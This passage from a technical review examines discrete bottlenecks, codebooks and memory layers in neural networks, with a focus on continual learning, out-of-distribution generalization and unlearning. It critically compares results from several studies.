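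The same method can quantize messages between separate agents. In one game, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding, and in another, a team must flee from ghosts. Each agent sees only part of the scene and sends the others an encoded version of its view. The adaptive version that passes messages through the quantizers in turn did better than a fixed quantizer in both games. But the fixed quantizer had one segment and 16 codes, the smallest size in the adaptive pool. The adaptive agents could send more information, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing the size helped. A fixed quantizer with 4 segments and 256 codes would have been a better test.

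### Related tests in transformers

Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiments in a large transformer. Tamkin and colleagues put their attention codebooks in a similar place, but they tested the model on the same kind of text they trained it on, so their results don't show whether codes help with unfamiliar text.

Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning*, tested a related layer in linear transformers, which use a simplified, faster form of attention. The layer helps compute the attention queries, keys and values, but isn't applied to the output. It looks up the most similar entries in a learned dictionary, takes a weighted average of the vectors stored with them, and adds a linear function of the input. The layer isn't a strict bottleneck because the weights and the added term are continuous.

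On Sort-of-CLEVR, the layer raised accuracy from 56.4 to 68.8 per cent on ternary questions and from 75.5 to 82.1 per cent on binary ones, but the best version had 1.13 million parameters, compared with 0.68 million for the original. A version with 0.80 million parameters reached 63.1 per cent on ternary questions and 79.5 per cent on binary ones. An earlier method without a dictionary, which refines the same vectors through repeated attention, reached 63.7 and 78.6 per cent with 0.83 million parameters.

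Park and colleagues also trained a language model with 44 million parameters on Wikipedia text, with their layer in 4 of its 16 layers. Perplexity fell from 37.5 to 37.0 in the best version and rose to 37.6 in the worst, while the method without a dictionary reached 37.2. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The most striking gain from discreteness comes from a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of this kind to solve chains of arithmetic modulo 23, where every result is a whole number from 0 to 22. A problem may give $x_7 = 20$, $x_{42} = 2$ and $x_{88} = 6$, then define $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}$, $x_{91} = x_{42} + x_{88}$ and $x_{101} = x_{23} \times x_{91}$.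 Each pass through the block works out the variables whose inputs are already known. Here the network should find 22 and 8 in one pass, then 15 in the next, since $22 \times 8 = 176$, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 23.

After each pass, the discrete version converts the state at every position into the most likely symbols, such as a variable's name and value, then turns these back into a vector for the next pass. If the vector for 22 is slightly off, this step restores the standard vector for 22 before the multiplication. Without this step, small errors can build up from pass to pass.

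Training used problems with up to 32 variables, and the tests went up to 128. A problem counted as solved only if every value was right. A transformer that wrote out its steps as text was nearly perfect up to 32 variables, but generalized only to about 40. The repeated network with continuous states did better, though its accuracy fell slowly as problems grew. Making the states discrete improved the results considerably, and also training the network to correct deliberate errors made them nearly perfect at all sizes.

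Altabaa and colleagues, however, tested an easier case than a learned codebook, because they chose the symbols themselves and trained the network on the correct value of each variable at every pass. Their results are good evidence that discrete states stop errors from building up when the right symbols are available. A network that learns its own codes has to find those symbols first. It also needs to correct errors outside the messages, since Liu and colleagues leave each part's own state continuous and errors could still build up there.

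## The discrete key-value bottleneck and learning without forgetting

Liu and colleagues test trained networks on unfamiliar inputs, whereas Träuble and colleagues designed the discrete key-value bottleneck for networks that keep training on new data and would otherwise forget what they learned before. Mixing old examples into the new training also reduces forgetting, but it requires storing and reprocessing those examples, which the bottleneck is meant to avoid.

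### From image to prediction

The model has four steps:

1. A frozen pretrained encoder turns the image into a vector $z$.
2. Fixed random matrices $R_1, \dots, R_G$ project $z$ to $G$ short vectors, one for each codebook.
3. Each codebook finds the key nearest to its short vector and outputs the value paired with that key.
4. The model averages the $G$ values and applies a softmax to get a probability for each class.

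If $c_{g,i}$ is key $i$ of codebook $g$ and $v_{g,i}$ its value, the prediction is

$$p = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} v_{g,i_g}\Big), \qquad i_g = \arg\min_i \lVert R_g z - c_{g,i} \rVert.$$

The main experiments use $G = 256$ codebooks with $C = 4{,}096$ pairs each, about a million pairs altogether, and the model selects 256 of them for each image. Each key has 14 numbers, and each value has one number per class, so a value works like a set of votes.

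Before training, moving averages spread the keys over the encoder's outputs, as in a VQ-VAE. This step needs images but no labels. The keys then stay fixed, and training changes only the values. Since no parameters before the choice of a key are trained, no gradient has to pass through that choice, so the model needs no straight-through estimator.

There is only one bottleneck, and it comes after the encoder, whose own layers stay continuous and are no easier to read than before.

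### Why keys and values are separate

In a codebook layer, the same vector determines when a code is active and what the code contributes. If training changes the vector to improve the output, the change also affects which activations select the code. With separate keys and values, training can change the output for a region of inputs without moving the region.

For an image with the correct answer $y$ (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), the gradient of the loss is

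$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_{g,i}} = \begin{cases} (p - y)/G & \text{if the image selects key } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An old image's prediction therefore stays exactly the same unless a new image selects one of the same keys.

An ordinary classifier has no such protection. Suppose a linear classifier has the score $wx + b$, which is positive for class A and negative for class B. Both $w$ and $b$ start at zero, and the classifier trains on the input 0.1, from class A, until the score there is 2. The score at 0.9 also rises, to about 2.16. The classifier then trains only on the input 0.9, from class B, until the score there is −2. Because both inputs share $w$ and $b$, the score at 0.1 drops to about −0.5, and the classifier now misclassifies that input. With keys at 0 and 1, each input would have its own value, and the scores would be 2 and −2.

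### Eight classes in a square

Träuble and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square. The points form eight separate clusters, one for each class, and training has four stages that each introduce two new classes. A linear classifier and a small neural network both learn the latest two classes and overwrite their earlier predictions.

The bottleneck for this task has a single codebook of 400 pairs and no encoder. Its keys are random points in the square, so on average each key covers 1/400 of the area. If a value starts as eight zeros, it gives every class a probability of 12.5 per cent. After one training step of size 1 on a point from class 3, the value's third number is 0.875 and the others are −0.125, which raises the probability of class 3 to 28 per cent. More steps bring it close to 100 per cent. When the next stage trains on two clusters elsewhere in the square, their points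 select other keys, so this value doesn't change.

The model retained all eight classes. After training, the researchers could also delete the key-value pairs that were never selected. A version with random projections and 20 codebooks of 20 pairs each worked just as well. The 20 keys in a single codebook divide the square too coarsely to separate eight clusters reliably, but each codebook divides it differently, so averaging their outputs can make finer distinctions.

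### What the theorem covers

The paper also proves a bound on the error when something shifts the inputs, for example a change in lighting. With $n$ training examples and probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{error on shifted inputs} \le \text{training loss} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2e/\delta)}{n}} + B + R.$$

$B$ is the average amount by which the shift raises the loss. $R$ measures how flexible the model is and applies only to models without the bottleneck. If every shifted input keeps its key, $B$ is zero for the bottleneck, because it fetches the same values as before and so makes the same prediction. A model without the bottleneck generally has some error from the shift even then.

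The bound is much weaker than it looks because, in the proof, the constant $c$ grows with the number of different key combinations that inputs can select. With 256 codebooks, nearly every image could have its own combination, which would make the bound very loose. The condition for $B = 0$ is also strict, since an image has to keep all 256 of its keys.

In practice, the models tolerate some shift. When Träuble and colleagues added random noise to the images, accuracy hardly changed until they were almost unrecognizable. A shift that changes a few of the 256 selected keys changes only a few of the votes, which may explain this tolerance better than the theorem does.

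The theorem also doesn't explain why the model remembers old classes. It takes the training loss on all $n$ examples as given, and a network that has forgotten half of them has a high training loss. The argument about gradients is the better explanation.

### Results on images

The main test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Training has five stages with two classes each, and each stage goes through its images 2,000 times. Training never returns to images from earlier stages, and the model gets no signal when a new stage begins. A classifier that retained only the last two classes would score at most 20 per cent.

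| Frozen encoder | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained with CLIP, on images and captions | 91.3 |
| ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs | 81.5 |
| ConvMixer trained on shrunken ImageNet photographs | 77.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 trained without labels (SwAV) | 66.3 |
| ResNet-50 trained without labels (DINO) | 62.5 |

With the ConvMixer encoder, SDMLP, a rival network based on a theory of human memory, reached 71 per cent, six points less than the bottleneck. The SDMLP researchers had also reported two methods that scored higher than SDMLP alone, but Träuble and colleagues leave those scores out. One method requires information about when a stage begins. The other was originally trained with only one pass through each stage's images, and it forgot badly when Träuble and colleagues retrained it with 2,000. Those are reasonable grounds, but 2,000 passes is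 an unusual requirement, and a method that learns in one pass may not need to work with that many.

The encoder matters much more than the choice between these two methods. The bottleneck can only separate classes that the encoder already separates, and it can't improve the encoder. (The SwAV and DINO features also come from an earlier layer, which may have lowered their scores.)

The strongest evidence that the model did not forget is that, with all five encoders, it reached about the same accuracy whether it saw the classes in stages or all together. The learned values differed by only 2 to 3 per cent between the two. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes in 500 stages, the CLIP version reached 49.0 per cent accuracy in stages and 49.9 per cent with all the classes together.

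### How many keys, and how much accuracy they cost

In experiments with the ResNet-50 encoder, keys of about 8 to 12 numbers worked best. Longer keys need more data to cover the space, while very short ones make it more likely that different classes share a key. Adding pairs or codebooks improved accuracy, though a quarter as many pairs did almost as well. With 256 or fewer pairs per codebook, training in stages did worse than training on everything at once. This fits the idea that forgetting comes from shared keys, which let a later class overwrite the values learned for an earlier one.

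Training images often share a key, even with 4,096 keys available. Most keys were each selected for between 5 and 75 images, while about 28 per cent were never selected. These dead keys do little harm here, and some might be useful for later classes.

If all the data is available at once, a linear classifier on the same encoder may do better than the bottleneck. The paper acknowledges "slightly lower performance" but gives no figure for the gap in its text. The ImageNet result of 49.9 per cent is also well below what the design can reach. *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (Shah, Träuble and colleagues, 2023) reported about 68 per cent with the same encoder and number of pairs. One likely reason is that the later study placed the keys using ImageNet photographs, while the earlier one used the much smaller images of CIFAR-100, though other settings also differed.

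### A version for text

*Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* puts the same kind of bottleneck after BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors but doesn't generate any. Unlike the image encoders, BERT outputs a vector for every token, so there are more ways to connect the two. Diera, Galke and colleagues compared twelve variants, which differ in four choices:

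- whether the model combines the token vectors before or after the bottleneck;
- whether it combines them by averaging or uses only a special token that stands for the whole text;
- whether it cuts the output into segments along the vector's numbers or along the sequence of tokens;
- whether a trained layer or a plain average turns the values into a prediction.

The best variant split each vector along its dimensions, quantized each token before averaging, and used a trained layer. Averaging before the bottleneck instead, with the other choices unchanged, lowered accuracy from 77.8 to 53.6 per cent on 20 Newsgroups, a set of online posts in 20 topics. Averaging over a long text probably blurs the differences needed to select different keys.

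These tests had no stages, so they show how the bottleneck affects accuracy when forgetting isn't an issue. On the posts, a frozen BERT with a linear classifier reached 72.1 per cent and a fully finetuned BERT reached 84.1. On news articles in eight classes, the bottleneck reached 96.0 per cent, compared with 95.9 for the frozen model and 98.0 for the finetuned one. In these tests, the bottleneck was at least as accurate as the frozen model but 2 to 6 points less accurate than the finetuned one.

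Diera and colleagues then trained in stages and compared the bottleneck with methods designed to prevent forgetting. The bottleneck in this table uses the plain average, which mostly did better than the trained layer in staged training. All inputs share the trained layer, so later stages can overwrite what it learned earlier.

| Accuracy (%) | Reviews of ten product types | Posts, ten pairs of topics | Four kinds of task |
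|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT, no special method | 87.4 | 96.4 | 71.9 |
| EWC, which protects important weights | 86.2 | 96.8 | 66.5 |
| DER++, which replays old examples | 84.3 | 59.7 | 70.6 |
| CTR, which adds special modules | 88.7 | 95.5 | 72.7 |
| Bottleneck, keys placed using all stages | 83.9 | 97.1 | 69.7 |
| Bottleneck, keys placed using Wikipedia | 82.1 | 96.3 | 68.8 |
| Bottleneck, keys moved before each stage | 81.0 | 59.7 | 58.1 |

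The last row shows why the keys have to stay fixed. If they move, an old text can select a different key, whose value is unrelated to that text. Placing the keys once with Wikipedia text works almost as well as using the real data, so data from later stages isn't needed in advance.

The bottleneck did worst on the product reviews, where the task at every stage is to decide whether a review is positive. Keeping inputs apart is a disadvantage when what a model learns from camera reviews would help it classify toy reviews.

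Otherwise, these results provide little evidence about forgetting, because a plain frozen BERT does about as well as the special methods. For the posts and the four kinds of task, the model has a separate output layer for each stage and is told which one to use. A harder test used one output layer for all classes and didn't tell the model which stage an example came from. On news articles in eight classes, one per stage, the bottleneck finished at 81.2 per cent and DER++ at 16.7. With 52 classes in 26 stages, the scores were 47.8 and 35.8. The other special methods either can't run in this setting or don't work well in it, so the bottleneck had little competition, but the gap on news articles is far too large to dismiss.

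The bottleneck is also fast. One pass through the product reviews took under 5 seconds per stage, about the same as plain frozen BERT, while CTR took 487 seconds.

All of these tasks are classification. Nobody appears to have tested the design in a model that generates text.

### Forgetting on purpose

If a class depends on particular pairs, deleting those pairs should make the model forget the class. Shah and colleagues tested this as a way to remove unwanted data. They recorded which pairs a class's images used, then blocked the most frequently used ones so that the images had to use the next nearest keys.

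With the CLIP encoder on CIFAR-10, blocking about 180,000 of the million pairs lowered accuracy on the chosen class from 96.5 per cent to zero, while accuracy on the other nine classes went from 92.6 to 92.9 per cent. The method needed no retraining and used about a thirtieth of the computation of SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the unwanted class. But storing the frozen encoder's outputs would have avoided most of SCRUB's computation, nearly all of which went into running the encoder repeatedly on the same images.

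The method can remove a class but not a single image. Blocking one photograph's keys sends it to neighbouring keys that other images of the same class have trained, so the prediction stays the same. Blocking many classes at once also harms the remaining ones, noticeably so beyond about six to eight classes of CIFAR-100. A serious weakness for private or dangerous information is that the method leaves the encoder unchanged. A model that never answers "car" may still have an encoder that represents cars well, and anyone with access to it could train a new classifier on top.

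*CodeUnlearn*, by Wu and colleagues, deletes codes inside a transformer instead, using codebook features without separate values. Its English-to-French translation model has a single codebook of 25,000 codes, eight of them active per token. To delete the codes for "love", the researchers compared sentences containing the word with copies that replaced it with an unrelated word, then removed the codes that were significantly more common in the originals.

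Deleting 207 codes made translations of sentences about love worse than before the model was trained to translate these texts. Other sentences also lost 38 per cent of the improvement from that training, by a standard measure of translation quality. Translations of sentences with "like" got worse too, which the paper counts as a success because "like" and "love" are related. Deleting the codes for the name "Julien" caused a 66 per cent loss on other sentences, while the loss for "captain" was only 10 per cent. With the "Julien" codes deleted, one translation called him "M. Rochester", because the model used the next best match in place of a deleted code and produced a wrong name when a gap would have been safer.

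### Updating a few memory slots in a language model

Work on generative language models has taken up a similar idea with memory layers. A memory layer holds a large table of keys and values. For each token it computes a query $q$, finds the set $S$ of keys that match best, and outputs

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i v_i, \qquad w = \text{softmax}_{i \in S}(q \cdot c_i),$$

followed by a step that scales the result according to the input. The weights are continuous and the residual stream goes around the layer, so this isn't a discrete bottleneck. But new training can still be limited to a few values.

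Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one MLP block of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. Each token reads 32 slots in each of four heads. Training all the slots that a batch reads still caused forgetting, since some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore ranks the slots by

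$$\frac{\text{reads of this slot in the batch}}{\text{all reads in the batch}} \times \ln\frac{N + 1}{N_i + 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison and $N_i$ the number of those that read slot $i$. It trains only the values of the top slots and freezes everything else.

Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads and there are 1,000 comparison batches. A slot with 200 reads that appears in 900 comparison batches scores $0.02 \times 0.105 = 0.002$. A slot with 50 reads that appears in only 9 comparison batches scores $0.005 \times 4.6 = 0.023$, so the method would train the second slot first.

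The model learned 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, with 500 slots trained at each step. Its score on unrelated factual questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent under full finetuning and 71 per cent under LoRA, neither of which taught the model the new facts any better. A single fact seems to involve about 100 to 500 slots, though training 25 was sometimes enough for the model to answer correctly. The model is much larger than any with codebook features. The test was narrow, though, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking up facts in a document would also work for trivia. They hope to extend the method to skills such as coding.

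A smaller study, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the advantage shrinks when the memory is added to an existing model. The study fitted memory layers to three layers of the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and trained it on four-option medical exam questions.

| Method | Medical questions (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Trivia questions (%) |
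|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Memory beside the MLP blocks | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Memory in place of the MLP blocks | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

The memory beside the MLP blocks caused almost no forgetting, but it learned only about half as much as LoRA. A fair comparison would measure LoRA's forgetting at the point where it had gained the same 2.5 points. These figures come from a rule that chooses slots by comparing how often each is read on the batch and on ordinary text. With the ranking formula above, the memory gained only 0.2 points. An earlier study by the same four researchers, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), found that neither rule was consistently better.

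Other approaches may make all this unnecessary. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, also finds that training fewer parameters consistently reduces forgetting, but calls access to old data the most reliable remedy. Putting new information in the prompt changes no parameters, although *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation required then grows with the length of the text.

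Nobody appears to have tried selective updates on a codebook transformer. The codes would first have to be split into keys and values. Selective updates might reduce forgetting, but they would create a new problem for interpretability. A code's effect on the output could change while the code stayed active on exactly the same words, so a label based on those words would no longer describe what the code does.
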